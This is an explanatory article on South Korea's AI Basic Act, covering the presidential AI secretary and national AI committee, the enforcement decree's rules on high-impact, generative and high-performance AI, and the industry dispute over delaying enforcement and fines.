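# South Korea's presidential AI secretary and the implementation of the AI Basic Act

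## The law and the offices that put it into effect

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full title is the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trust. The National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act commits the state to building up an AI industry and places duties on companies whose AI could mislead or harm people. Some English texts call it the AI Framework Act. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a translator's note that "basic" and "framework" translate the same Korean word.

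The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) writes and enforces the later rules that contain much of the law's detail. The National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the president, sets the direction of AI policy across government. The Senior Presidential Secretary for AI Future Planning (the AI secretary) coordinates the ministries. The post was created in June 2025, half a year after the Act passed.

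### How the Act came to pass

The Assembly received the first bill for a basic AI law in July 2020, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), and took more than four years to agree on a law. The final text merges 19 bills, all from the Assembly elected in 2024. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, counts five from the then ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides. One of the opposition sponsors, Lee Hae-min, later became the second AI secretary.

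The responsible standing committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, and the judiciary committee followed on 17 December. Between those votes, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The Assembly still passed the bill, with 260 members voting for it, according to Korea Economic Daily's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly*. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the law professor Kyoungjin Choi calls this overwhelming bipartisan support.

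The AI Basic Act combines promotion and regulation partly because concern about AI's risks arose after the government had begun promoting the industry. *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2025) traces a policy that began with competitiveness alone. A 2019 national strategy aimed to make the country the world's third most digitally competitive by 2030, and a 2022 plan promised $786 million for AI chips. Meanwhile, scandals were drawing attention to the risks. In 2021 a company withdrew its chatbot iLuda within two weeks of launch, after it produced racist and discriminatory remarks. The developers had trained it on private chat logs without the users' consent. In 2024 Telegram users, mostly teenagers, circulated sexually explicit AI-made images of people they knew. The Assembly responded to the second scandal with a separate criminal law, and the AI Basic Act does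 not deal explicitly with sexual or political deepfakes, so the scandals help explain the demand for safeguards more than the Act's specific clauses.

When the Act passed, the science minister also argued that a settled law would remove uncertainty for companies and so encourage large investments. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a paper from a state research institute, Yang (양, 2025) places the Act between a European model that stresses basic rights and an American one that stresses industry, and finds that it leans towards industry.

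The Act has more articles on promoting AI than on regulating it. The Ministry of Science and ICT's amended Act (2026) has 46 articles, and 17 of them make up the chapter on developing technology and industry, with headings on training data, start-ups, skilled workers and data centres. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, set out what companies must do about transparency, safety and high-impact AI, and when a foreign company must appoint a domestic agent. Counting articles is a crude measure, since one strict article can burden a company more than ten supportive ones help it. Still, the count fits Korean lawmakers' boast that 80 to 90 per cent of the Act concerns promotion.

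The duties fall on AI business operators, meaning companies that develop and provide AI and companies that offer products or services using AI from others. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) sorts them by the kind of AI on offer:

- Providers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, must tell users that the service runs on AI and mark the output as made by AI (the labelling duty).
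- Providers of high-impact AI, which may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in a listed area such as health care or hiring, must manage its risks and protect the people who use it.
- Providers of high-performance AI, meaning AI trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also meets other criteria, must take extra safety measures.

The Act is the second comprehensive AI law in the world by date of adoption, though some accounts call it the first. The European Union completed its AI Act in the first half of 2024. The science ministry described the Korean law as the second on the day it passed, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, a US government page, also calls it the second.

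The order changes if the laws are compared by when they took effect. The EU's law formally entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages: rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, a large part of the rest from August 2026, and rules for high-risk systems later. Korea set a single starting date for its main duties, so its law was operating as a whole while the EU's was still being phased in. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) calls the Korean law the first national law of its kind, which is also defensible because the EU is not a nation.

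### Act, decree and guidelines

Companies have to read three layers of text to know their legal obligations. The first is the Act, which only the National Assembly can change. The second is the enforcement decree, which the president issues after the science ministry has drafted it and put it out for public comment. The decree is as binding on companies as the Act, but it covers only matters that the Act delegates to it. The government can amend the decree without a vote in the Assembly.

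The guidelines come last and explain how the science ministry interprets the Act and the decree and how a company might comply. They are not legally binding, but a company that departs from them takes a risk, because the ministry also investigates suspected breaches of the law and imposes the fines.

High-impact AI shows how the layers divide the work. Article 2 of the Act lists ten areas of use:

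- energy supply
- drinking water
- health services
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- judgements that weigh heavily on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of schoolchildren

An eleventh entry covers other areas "as prescribed by Presidential Decree", so the government could bring a new field under the high-impact rules by decree. A guideline could only explain whether the list already covers a particular tool, such as one for ranking loan applicants.

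The rest of the law uses the same technique. Sam Jungyun Choi, Ko and colleagues note in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* that the Act leaves many technical details of the obligations to the decree. For example, the Act makes extra safety duties depend on the amount of computing used in training, and the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Delegation makes it easier to update the rules as the technology changes. It also meant that companies could not know the full extent of their duties when the Act passed, and that whoever drafted the decree would settle questions the Assembly had left open.

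### The AI secretary

Lee Jae-myung became president on 4 June 2025 with a promise to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Two days later he reorganised the presidential office. Bizhankook's *President Lee Jae-myung Appoints Policy Chief Kim Yong-beom and Senior Secretaries* lists a new office of the senior secretary for AI and future planning, set up to foster the AI industry, advance high technology and address population decline and the climate crisis. On 15 June the president named Ha Jung-woo as the office's first head. The AI secretary reports to the president's chief of staff for policy, according to The Korea Times (2025).

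The remit is wider than the short title suggests. Jung (정, 2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다*, a newspaper column arguing that the holder is more than an "AI secretary", names four units in the office:

- national AI policy
- science and technology research
- population policy
- climate, environment and energy

The AI Basic Act fits best within the remit of the first of these offices, which also follows the rest of the government's AI programme. Lee Ji-soo, a former Samsung Electronics executive, took over the office in November 2026 from Kim Woo-chang, who returned to academia.

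Ha came to the post from Naver, the Korean internet company, where he had spent nine years in AI research and led development of its Korean large language model. His best-known cause was "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own AI capability and models that reflect its language and values. In lectures before the appointment, he proposed that the government secure AI chips and supply them to domestic companies, which in return would release their models openly for others to build on.

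Ha had also taken a position on the law itself at a National Assembly seminar on the planned legislation on 31 July 2024, when he was head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo* reports that he called for a basic AI law and presented AI as a matter of national security, but advised the Assembly to prepare the law carefully. Since a good law would take time, he suggested moving faster with separate acts on industrial promotion and AI literacy.

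In his book *AI War 2.0*, Ha argued for an independent AI ministry with its own budget and real power to coordinate policy, according to Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book*. He accepted a more modest job. The science ministry remained the lead ministry for AI, and its minister now holds the rank of deputy prime minister.

The AI secretary has few formal powers. The Act predates the post, and none of its article headings mentions the secretary. Article 6 makes the science minister responsible for a master plan for AI every three years, while Articles 7 and 8 establish the national committee and its functions. The secretary's influence rests mainly on access to the president and the ability to convene ministries. The government did create a formal mechanism for convening ministries, which it placed inside the committee.

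### The committee, the council and the ministry

President Yoon launched the National AI Strategy Committee in September 2024 as the National AI Committee, and the Act gave it a statutory basis three months later. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025, separate from the Act's enforcement decree, renamed and strengthened it. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two versions. Membership rose from 45 to 50 and the number of vice-chairs from one to three, with the private-sector vice-chair now serving full time. The new committee can also decide on long-term national strategy, coordinate AI policies and projects between ministries, and check whether ministries carry them out. An amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, wrote the new name into Article 7. Some English sources call the body the Presidential Council on National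 Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

The same decree of September 2025 created a council of chief AI officers, the senior officials, usually vice-ministers, who are responsible for each ministry's AI work. The president picks the council's chair from the members of the committee. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*, published as the committee was preparing to convene the council, reported that the AI secretary was the council's chair and the head of the committee's support team was its secretary. The rule implies that the AI secretary also sits on the committee, and a later president could give the chair to another member.

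By October 2026 the council had met five times. Park (박, 2026) reports in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* that the council expanded from 28 agencies to 42 at its fifth meeting. The agenda included the committee's framework for AI legislation, the science ministry's preparations for a public AI service, and an interior ministry data project. Lee Hae-min, chairing the council for the first time, said that barriers between ministries slow good policies. A council that meets so rarely can settle disputes and align timetables, but it is poorly suited to drafting legal text.

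The National AI Strategy Committee's own influence is easiest to see in its action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which it issued jointly with the science ministry in February 2026 and which also serves as the master plan for 2026 to 2028. The AI secretary's council discussed the draft before the committee completed it. The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, most of them with a named ministry and a deadline. Ministries are responsible for most of the work. The science ministry leads on 121 of the recommendations, followed by the education ministry with 32, while the committee kept nine for itself.

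Jang (장, 2026), in the ZDNet Korea report *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다*, writes that the presidential office is meant to coordinate the ministries, the committee to set medium- and long-term strategy, and the science ministry to carry policy out. In practice the division is less clear, because the committee's decree also gives it a coordinating role, and the AI secretary does much of the office's formal coordinating through a council that belongs to the committee. Jang reports a worry in the industry that several bodies could review the same project, and sees a risk of overlap with the ministry if the committee moves into project details or the presidential office into execution.

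Responsibility for the AI Basic Act itself is clearer. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), under its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced the draft enforcement decree as its own work. It also writes the guidelines, answers companies that ask whether their system counts as high-impact, and enforces the law. There is little public evidence that the AI secretary shaped particular clauses of the decree. The closest documented link is the committee's first plenary session in September 2025, where, according to Seungmin Helen Lee, the committee discussed the approach to the lower-level rules. Ha was AI secretary at the time and could have argued for a view there or in private, but public accounts of the session do not attribute any part of the draft to him.

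## What the enforcement decree and guidelines require

The science ministry reported its first draft of the enforcement decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025. It planned to finish by the end of the year (Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*), but President Lee signed the final text three weeks late, on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). The decree took effect with the Act the next day.

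### From the first draft to the final text

On 17 September 2025 the ministry published drafts of the documents that accompany the decree. BSA, a trade association for software companies, lists two ministerial notices and five guidelines. The notices set technical details on safety and operators' duties. The guidelines explain how to identify high-impact AI, what its operators must do, and how to handle safety, transparency and impact assessments.

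The formal consultation on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened it with a press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which promised only the "minimum necessary" regulation. The ministry had consulted the authorities for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and privacy to avoid regulating companies twice. Under the draft, a company that carries out equivalent duties under another law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, also satisfies the AI Basic Act. In its comments of 22 December, the business association BSA repeated concerns it had raised in October and discussed additional duties that it described as newly introduced.

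The consultation led to few substantive changes in the rules for companies. The computing threshold for high-performance AI stayed the same, as did the size thresholds for foreign companies, the exceptions to the labelling duty and the five-year period for keeping records. Most article numbers moved up by one, so commentaries on the draft cite Article 22 for the transparency rules that are now in Article 23.

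The November draft would have required a foreign company of any size to appoint a domestic representative once the ministry asked it for data about an AI incident. Under the final decree, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) describes it, a company below the size thresholds needs a representative only after the ministry has fined it for defying a corrective order. This narrower requirement has little practical effect while the ministry is generally not imposing fines.

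According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry released its guideline on identifying high-impact AI on 22 January and revised it a week later, and it released the revised transparency guideline on 27 January. Companies had seen drafts since September, but they received the final versions only after the law took effect.

### Which systems count as high-impact

An AI system qualifies as high-impact based on whether a company uses it in a listed area and how seriously it could affect people.

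The ten areas named in Article 2 of the Act differ in breadth. In CSET's translation, biometric analysis counts only when it is used for criminal investigations or arrests, so that entry doesn't cover face recognition on an office door. Student assessment covers nurseries and schools but not universities. The entry on individual rights is much more open-ended. It covers judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments", so other kinds of judgement can also qualify.

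Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised this vagueness at a seminar on 16 November 2026. Kim (김, 2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, an article for ZDNet Korea, that Kang asked whether the entry covers setting insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. Kang wanted a definition precise enough for companies to predict which uses count as high-impact, but did not want all of these uses included.

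For the second test, Article 25 of the decree directs companies to consider how the system could affect basic rights, how severe and frequent the harm could be, and what is particular to the sector. A hospital might use AI to answer questions about parking and to rank emergency patients. Both uses are in health care, but only a mistake in the ranking could kill someone. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a checklist from a Korean law practice, therefore advises companies to look beyond the sector's name and record how people use the output in real decisions.

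The degree of human involvement therefore matters. Kang argued that if an employee consults an AI score before rejecting a job applicant, the company has to establish how much the score influenced the result. Reading the whole file may reduce the system's influence considerably, but approving every recommendation leaves it unchanged. Kang said the criteria for such cases need to be clearer. The Act also requires human supervision of high-impact AI, so it would be odd if a nominal reviewer were enough to take a system out of that category.

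Under Article 33 of the Act, a company must first assess for itself whether its system is high-impact, before it offers the product or service. If it cannot decide, it can send the science ministry a description of the service and ask for confirmation. The ministry generally has 30 days to reply and can extend that once, by another 30 days, if it explains the delay in writing. According to the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a company that concludes that its system is high-impact can start complying without asking for confirmation.

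### What operators of high-impact AI must do

Article 34 of the Act requires an operator of high-impact AI to:

- draw up and run a plan for managing risks
- explain, as far as is technically possible, the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training
- protect users
- have people supervise the system
- document these measures

The article also requires operators to take any further safety measures that the National AI Strategy Committee adopts by resolution, so the committee can directly add to companies' duties.

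Article 27 of the decree requires the operator to keep its records for five years. The operator must also publish the main points of its risk and explanation plans, its measures to protect users, and the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system, but it can leave out trade secrets.

In its guideline, the ministry interprets these duties with small companies in mind. Existing staff can take on risk management alongside their other work, though the ministry recommends keeping them independent of the development team. Companies do not have to watch a system around the clock, provided someone has the authority to step in when it behaves abnormally. They should explain serious decisions in detail and can describe minor ones in general terms. They also need a procedure for objections, such as having a human expert reconsider the decision.

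Many companies build services on AI they buy from a developer. Under the decree, if the developer has already dealt with risk management, explanation and user protection, the buyer can rely on that work unless it significantly changes what the system does. The buyer still has to supervise the system and keep records. Under the guideline's broad interpretation of "significant change", a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system takes on the duties of a developer. A start-up that makes a hiring tool from another company's language model therefore cannot rely on the model maker's compliance work. It can ask the model maker for information, but the decree requires the developer only to make an effort to cooperate.

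The ministerial notice on operators' duties says that companies "must" regularly review and update their risk plans, but under Article 34 the minister can only recommend that companies follow the notice. An operator could presumably meet the Act's requirements in another way, although it would have to persuade the ministry that it had done so.

The impact assessment requirement is less strict still. Under Article 35, which the ministry quotes in its *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), operators need only "endeavour" to assess in advance how a high-impact product or service affects people's basic rights. They have a commercial incentive to do so, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The assessment must identify the groups and rights at stake, the nature and extent of the effects, and how people will use the system. It must also cover the evaluation method, steps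 to prevent harm and compensate for it, and a plan for improvements. The ministry gives the example of a hiring tool that discriminates against job seekers on grounds of sex, which would violate their right to equality.

### Labelling

Article 31 of the Act and Article 23 of the decree contain three separate requirements, which discussions of the labelling duty often run together.

| Requirement | What it covers | How a company can comply |
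|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Products and services that run on generative or high-impact AI | Tell users beforehand, for example in the contract, the manual, the terms of service or on screen |
| Marking of output | Content made by generative AI | Add a mark that people can perceive or one that a machine can read |
| Clear notice for realistic fakes | AI-made content that is hard to tell from reality | Use a label that people can clearly recognise, taking account of users' age and physical condition |

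The advance notice and marking requirements have two exceptions. A company does not have to state what is already apparent from the product's name, packaging, screen or output. The requirements also do not cover AI that a company uses solely for its own internal business. The consultation draft allowed the ministry to add further exceptions by ministerial notice as the technology changes.

The duties apply to companies that supply AI, not to people who use it. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter for the content industry, gives the example of a producer who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora. OpenAI is an AI business operator, but the producer is only a user and has no duty under the Act to label the video. By the same reasoning, the Act can ensure that a fake carries a label when it leaves the service, but it places no duty on someone who later removes the label and posts the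 fake online, though another law may forbid this.

The ministry's transparency guideline partly addresses this by distinguishing where the content appears. According to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, companies can label content flexibly within their own service but need to mark it more clearly when it leaves.

An invisible watermark in an image's pixels lets software recognise the image as AI-made without changing what people see. The ministry accepts invisible marks for ordinary output, but only if the company also tells people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. The consultation draft already required some human-readable guidance alongside a machine-readable mark.

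Requiring a written or spoken notice as well could defeat the purpose of an invisible mark, which companies choose to avoid covering part of an illustration or interrupting a song. How serious this problem is depends on where the notice has to appear. A message beside the download button would leave the illustration uncovered, but a person who later receives the file from a friend would not see the message and would need detection software to find the mark. The notice would then reach the first user, who usually knows that AI made the picture, but not later recipients, who are the most likely to be misled.

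Jeong Ju-yeon (2026), a researcher at the start-up organisation Startup Alliance, writes in *AI기본법 ‘표시의무’, 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* that the industry broadly accepts the aim of labelling but doubts that labels will survive as content circulates. Companies also ask what counts as AI output when AI has only edited or converted something a person made. Jeong warns that if the same rule covers every such case, companies may comply as a formality while users gain little protection.

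### High-performance AI

The extra safety duties in Article 32 of the Act apply to an AI system only if it meets all three criteria in Article 24 of the decree:

- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations in total
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it is likely to have a wide and significant effect on people's basic rights

The first criterion counts every operation during training, however long the training takes. When the ministry published the draft, it cited California, which uses the same threshold, and the EU, whose threshold of 10^25 operations is one-tenth as high.

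A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of a model's parameters, the adjustable values inside it, by the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameter should change. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

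6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is 10 per cent below the Korean threshold and nine times the European one. With the same number of parameters, the developer would reach the Korean threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. The estimate counts only those parameters, so a very large model can still fall well below 10^26.

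The other two criteria require judgement. One requires the technology to be among the most advanced, so a model could presumably drop out of the category as newer ones overtake it, even though its training compute stays the same.

An operator whose system meets all three criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also set up an organisation-wide system for managing those risks and submit the results to the science minister.

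### Foreign companies

The Act also covers AI from abroad if it affects users or markets in South Korea. Under Article 36 of the Act and Article 29 of the decree, an AI business operator with no address or place of business in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, which the US law firm Cooley converts to about $681 million
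- revenue of 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a fine for violating a corrective order

The first condition covers large companies even if AI is a small part of their business, while the second and third can cover much smaller AI specialists. The representative submits the safety results for high-performance AI, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its high-impact duties. This gives the ministry a contact in South Korea, which matters most for companies it could otherwise reach only abroad.

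### A bank that screens loan applicants

A bank might develop its own AI and use it to decide who gets a loan. This system looks like a clear case of high-impact AI, because the Act names loan assessment and a refusal can seriously affect the applicant. But the duties fall only on AI business operators, and it is uncertain whether the bank is one.

Both kinds of operator, the developer and the company that builds on a developer's AI, must "provide" something to fall under the Act. At the November 2026 seminar, Kang pointed out that the bank could claim to be neither, because it provides customers with a loan, uses the AI only internally, and did not obtain it from another developer. On that reading, the bank would have no duty to tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang considered this a serious gap, because people who do not know about the AI cannot challenge its result or seek a remedy.

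Kang argued only that the law's wording leaves room to claim that such a bank is exempt, and called for lawmakers or the ministry to close that gap. There are good reasons to reject the bank's reading. It would make little sense for the Act to name loan assessment as a high-impact use and then exempt a lender for writing its own software. Shin & Kim also count a company that develops generative AI and provides loan-screening services as an operator in both senses. But their example assumes that the company provides screening as a service, and whether a bank does so when it screens its own customers is the point in dispute.

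The guideline on operators' duties does not make clear how the Act applies to a company that builds a system for its own use. Its definitions repeat the Act's word "provide", and its answers to common questions do not cover such a company. One answer does confirm that a company that buys a system and only runs it needs a risk plan.

Even if the bank is an operator, the applicant may not be entitled to advance notice, for two reasons. First, the bank could invoke the exception for AI that it uses solely for internal business, although a decision about a customer is hard to describe as purely internal. Second, the notice is owed to "users", whom the Act defines as people who receive an AI product or service. A loan applicant fits better under "affected persons", the Act's separate term for people whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product or service seriously affects.

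Other rules give applicants some protection in the meantime. South Korea's privacy law lets people object to automated decisions and ask for an explanation (Ko, Kim and colleagues, *South Korea Trends and Developments*, 2025). The financial regulator's revised AI guideline, in force since 22 June 2026, makes employees responsible for final decisions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026). But once an employee formally makes the decision, the bank can argue that it was not automated, which may weaken the applicant's claim to an explanation under privacy law.

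## The dispute over delay and the grace period for fines

Business groups began asking for more time two months after the Act passed. At a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, proposed starting with the provisions that promote the industry and phasing in the duties after a grace period of two to three years. Park argued that putting regulation first could burden the whole industry because no country had yet enforced such a law in full, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Park also wanted the decree to widen the exemptions from the labelling duty.

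Park also warned of American tariffs, but as a possible response to separate online platform rules that the Fair Trade Commission was promoting. The US government's later advice to exporters is fairly mild about the AI Basic Act itself. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* calls the law less prescriptive than the EU's and says South Korea remains attractive, partly because of the transition period.

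### From delaying the duties to delaying enforcement

On 17 April 2025 lawmakers from the Democratic Party, the largest in the Assembly, proposed a bill to postpone by three years Articles 31 to 35, which contain most of the duties on companies. One of them, Hwang Jung-a, said that premature regulation could make the country miss its chance to become an AI power, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). The bill did not postpone Article 36, so large foreign companies would still have needed a domestic representative, although the representative would have had little to do until the other duties took effect.

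The Assembly did not enact the delay in time, so all five articles took effect with the rest of the Act. Hwang had already narrowed her demands. At a parliamentary audit on 29 October 2025, she asked for ventures and start-ups to be spared investigations and fines for about three years, though the duties would still apply to them. She cited the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, on the risk to Korean competitiveness. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, replied that the government was considering a grace period for both investigations and fines, as Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reports.

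On 6 January 2026, Hwang and Startup Alliance held a roundtable at the National Assembly, where the Korea Startup Forum asked for clear standards and help with compliance costs. Hwang promised to keep improving the law after it took effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*.

### What start-ups feared

Start-ups worried about investigations at least as much as fines. Article 40 of the Act lets officials visit a company and examine its books and documents after a complaint or report. At a meeting with the science ministry in April 2025, one founder said that responding to a malicious complaint could destroy a start-up, which has no legal team and would have to take staff off other work. The ministry offered to write exceptions into the decree. Participants replied that officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked unless the criteria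 were clear, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

In September, the ministry said it could skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if the complainant sought personal gain or wanted to obstruct officials. This reduced the risk from malicious competitors, but left the ministry to judge the complainant's motives.

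Start-ups also feared that they would be liable if a customer removed the AI label. For example, a film company might use a start-up's AI video-editing software, then remove the AI mark before showing the film. The start-ups wanted the labelling duty to fall on the service provider closest to the audience. The final rules bind the AI provider and not its users, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, so the duty stays with the start-up in this example. At the January roundtable, Jung Jieun, the head of a company called KODIT, still objected to holding AI businesses responsible for users who remove watermarks.

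The most quoted figure in the dispute comes from a Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI start-ups, reported on 3 December 2025, which found that 2 per cent, or two companies, had a plan for complying. Another 48.5 per cent did not know the details of the law and had not prepared, and the same share knew about the law but had not done enough. Few start-ups were ready partly because the ministry had not finished the rules. In April it had planned to complete the decree by the end of June, but in December it was still consulting on a draft.

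The survey also asked which provision would restrict companies most:

- certification of reliability and safety (27.7 per cent)
- transparency about datasets (23.8 per cent)
- designation, registration and verification of high-risk AI (17.8 per cent)
- labelling of generative AI output (15.8 per cent)

The most common answer is odd, because certification under the Act is voluntary, as ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) notes. Some start-ups apparently feared a duty that the law does not impose, and they needed clearer information more than a postponement. According to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, Startup Alliance itself warned that deferring investigations or keeping fines small would not remove the regulatory risk. It asked for concrete criteria for high-impact AI and for labelling rules that vary with the medium and the risk.

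### The case that the Act regulates too much

Foreign technology associations focused on the wording of the decree. CCIA (2025), a trade association based in Washington, asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their own services. It also wanted "user" to mean only the final recipient of a product. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, also commented on the drafts.

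In a broader analysis of the September draft, ITIF supported a national AI strategy and much of the industrial policy but argued that the duties would undermine both. It first criticized the Act's definition of an AI system, which it considered broad enough to cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. ITIF would limit the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters are unknown to the provider or user.

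Narrowing the definition of AI would affect fewer companies than it might appear to, since the main duties apply only to generative, high-impact and high-performance AI. It would matter for a spreadsheet model only if the model were used for something like loan assessment. The narrower definition could then exempt a simple scoring formula, even though a wrongful refusal harms the applicant as much as one made by a more complex system.

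ITIF also wanted to abolish mandatory labels. It argued that labels are easy to remove and that audiences used to them may assume anything unlabeled is genuine. It proposed voluntary standards for recording where content comes from, better media literacy, and laws against specific harms such as deceptive campaign material. The concern about false confidence is serious, but it also applies to voluntary standards, because people who want to deceive have no reason to adopt them.

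ITIF argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk for high-performance AI, since fine-tuning can make a model much more capable with little extra computing. It wanted the government's AI safety institute to test systems after release instead. The decree's other two criteria partly address this objection, because a large but harmless model does not qualify on computing power alone, but a dangerous model below the threshold is still not subject to the extra duties.

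For high-impact AI, ITIF preferred measurable performance standards to risk plans and assessments, which companies could complete without making their systems safer. Each ministry would then have to define acceptable results in its field, such as a maximum error rate for medical systems. Until such standards exist, records at least let investigators find out what a company knew and did.

Much of this programme needed a vote in the Assembly, but the ministry could grant ITIF's request for warnings before fines on its own. It had already proposed a guidance period when it presented its first draft on 8 September, The Asia Business Daily reported. ITIF's analysis discusses that draft, so the analysis cannot have prompted the idea. The Korean internet companies' request in February is a more plausible influence, and Digital Today later described the grace period as a response to concerns about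 the industry's growth.

### The case that it regulates too little

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the same September draft largely "an empty shell" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025), written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Min argued that the ministry had postponed the penalties and then narrowed the duties. It had not used its power to add areas to the high-impact list, and it had set a high computing threshold. Min thought a maximum fine of 30 million won would deter few companies even after the grace period, and expected effective oversight to come from privacy law, which has its own enforcement agency.

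Later reports support the claim that the duties apply to few systems. In September 2025 the government knew of no model that met the computing standard, though it expected some soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. When the Act took effect, KoreaTechDesk reported that only Level 4 self-driving vehicles, which need no human driver under set conditions, counted as high-impact. A possible explanation, from Digital Today, is that the ministry excludes systems if a person takes part in the final decision. If so, many hiring and lending tools would be exempt from the high-impact duties.

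In the article, Min overstates the grace period by calling it "multi-year", when the ministry had promised only that it would last at least one year. Min also plays down the duties that remain for smaller foreign AI specialists and for companies that rely on a developer's compliance work.

ITIF and Min disagree partly because ITIF looks at what a company must do to comply, while Min looks at what happens if it does not. Both can be right, since a careful company may spend a good deal on labels and risk plans while a careless competitor ignores them at little cost. Suspending fines widens that difference in cost.

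### What the ministry decided

The ministry announced its decision on 24 December 2025, two days after the consultation closed. It refused to suspend the duties and said that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The comments had focused on five subjects:

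- who counts as an AI business operator, and how duties differ by type of business
- transparency
- safety
- the procedure for confirming high-impact AI
- the duties of high-impact operators

According to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025), the ministry said it would include as many of the main points as possible in its notices and guidelines. Companies therefore had a better chance of softening the ministry's interpretation of the rules than of softening the binding text.

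The suspended fines can reach 30 million won, about $21,000. They do not apply directly to every breach. Shin & Kim and Cooley describe the sanctions as follows:

| Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|
| Failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI | Fine |
| Failing to appoint a required domestic representative | Fine |
| Refusing a government inspection | Fine |
| Failing to mark AI output | Corrective order |
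| Failing to meet the main high-impact duties | Corrective order |
| Disobeying a corrective order | Fine |

A company that leaves its images unmarked thus risks a fine only if the ministry orders it to add the marks and it refuses.

Accounts of the grace period differ on whether it also covers investigations, mainly because the Ministry of Science and ICT changed its plan. In September 2025, the ministry planned to withhold only fines while continuing to investigate and issue corrective orders. In its November press release, it again promised a grace period only for fines, and said it was still collecting opinions on the period's length and operation. The ministry extended the grace period to investigations in a statement of 21 January 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

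Under the January terms, both suspensions last at least one year. The ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Shin & Kim understand the suspension to include corrective orders, which makes sense because the same article of the Act grants the powers to investigate and to issue those orders.

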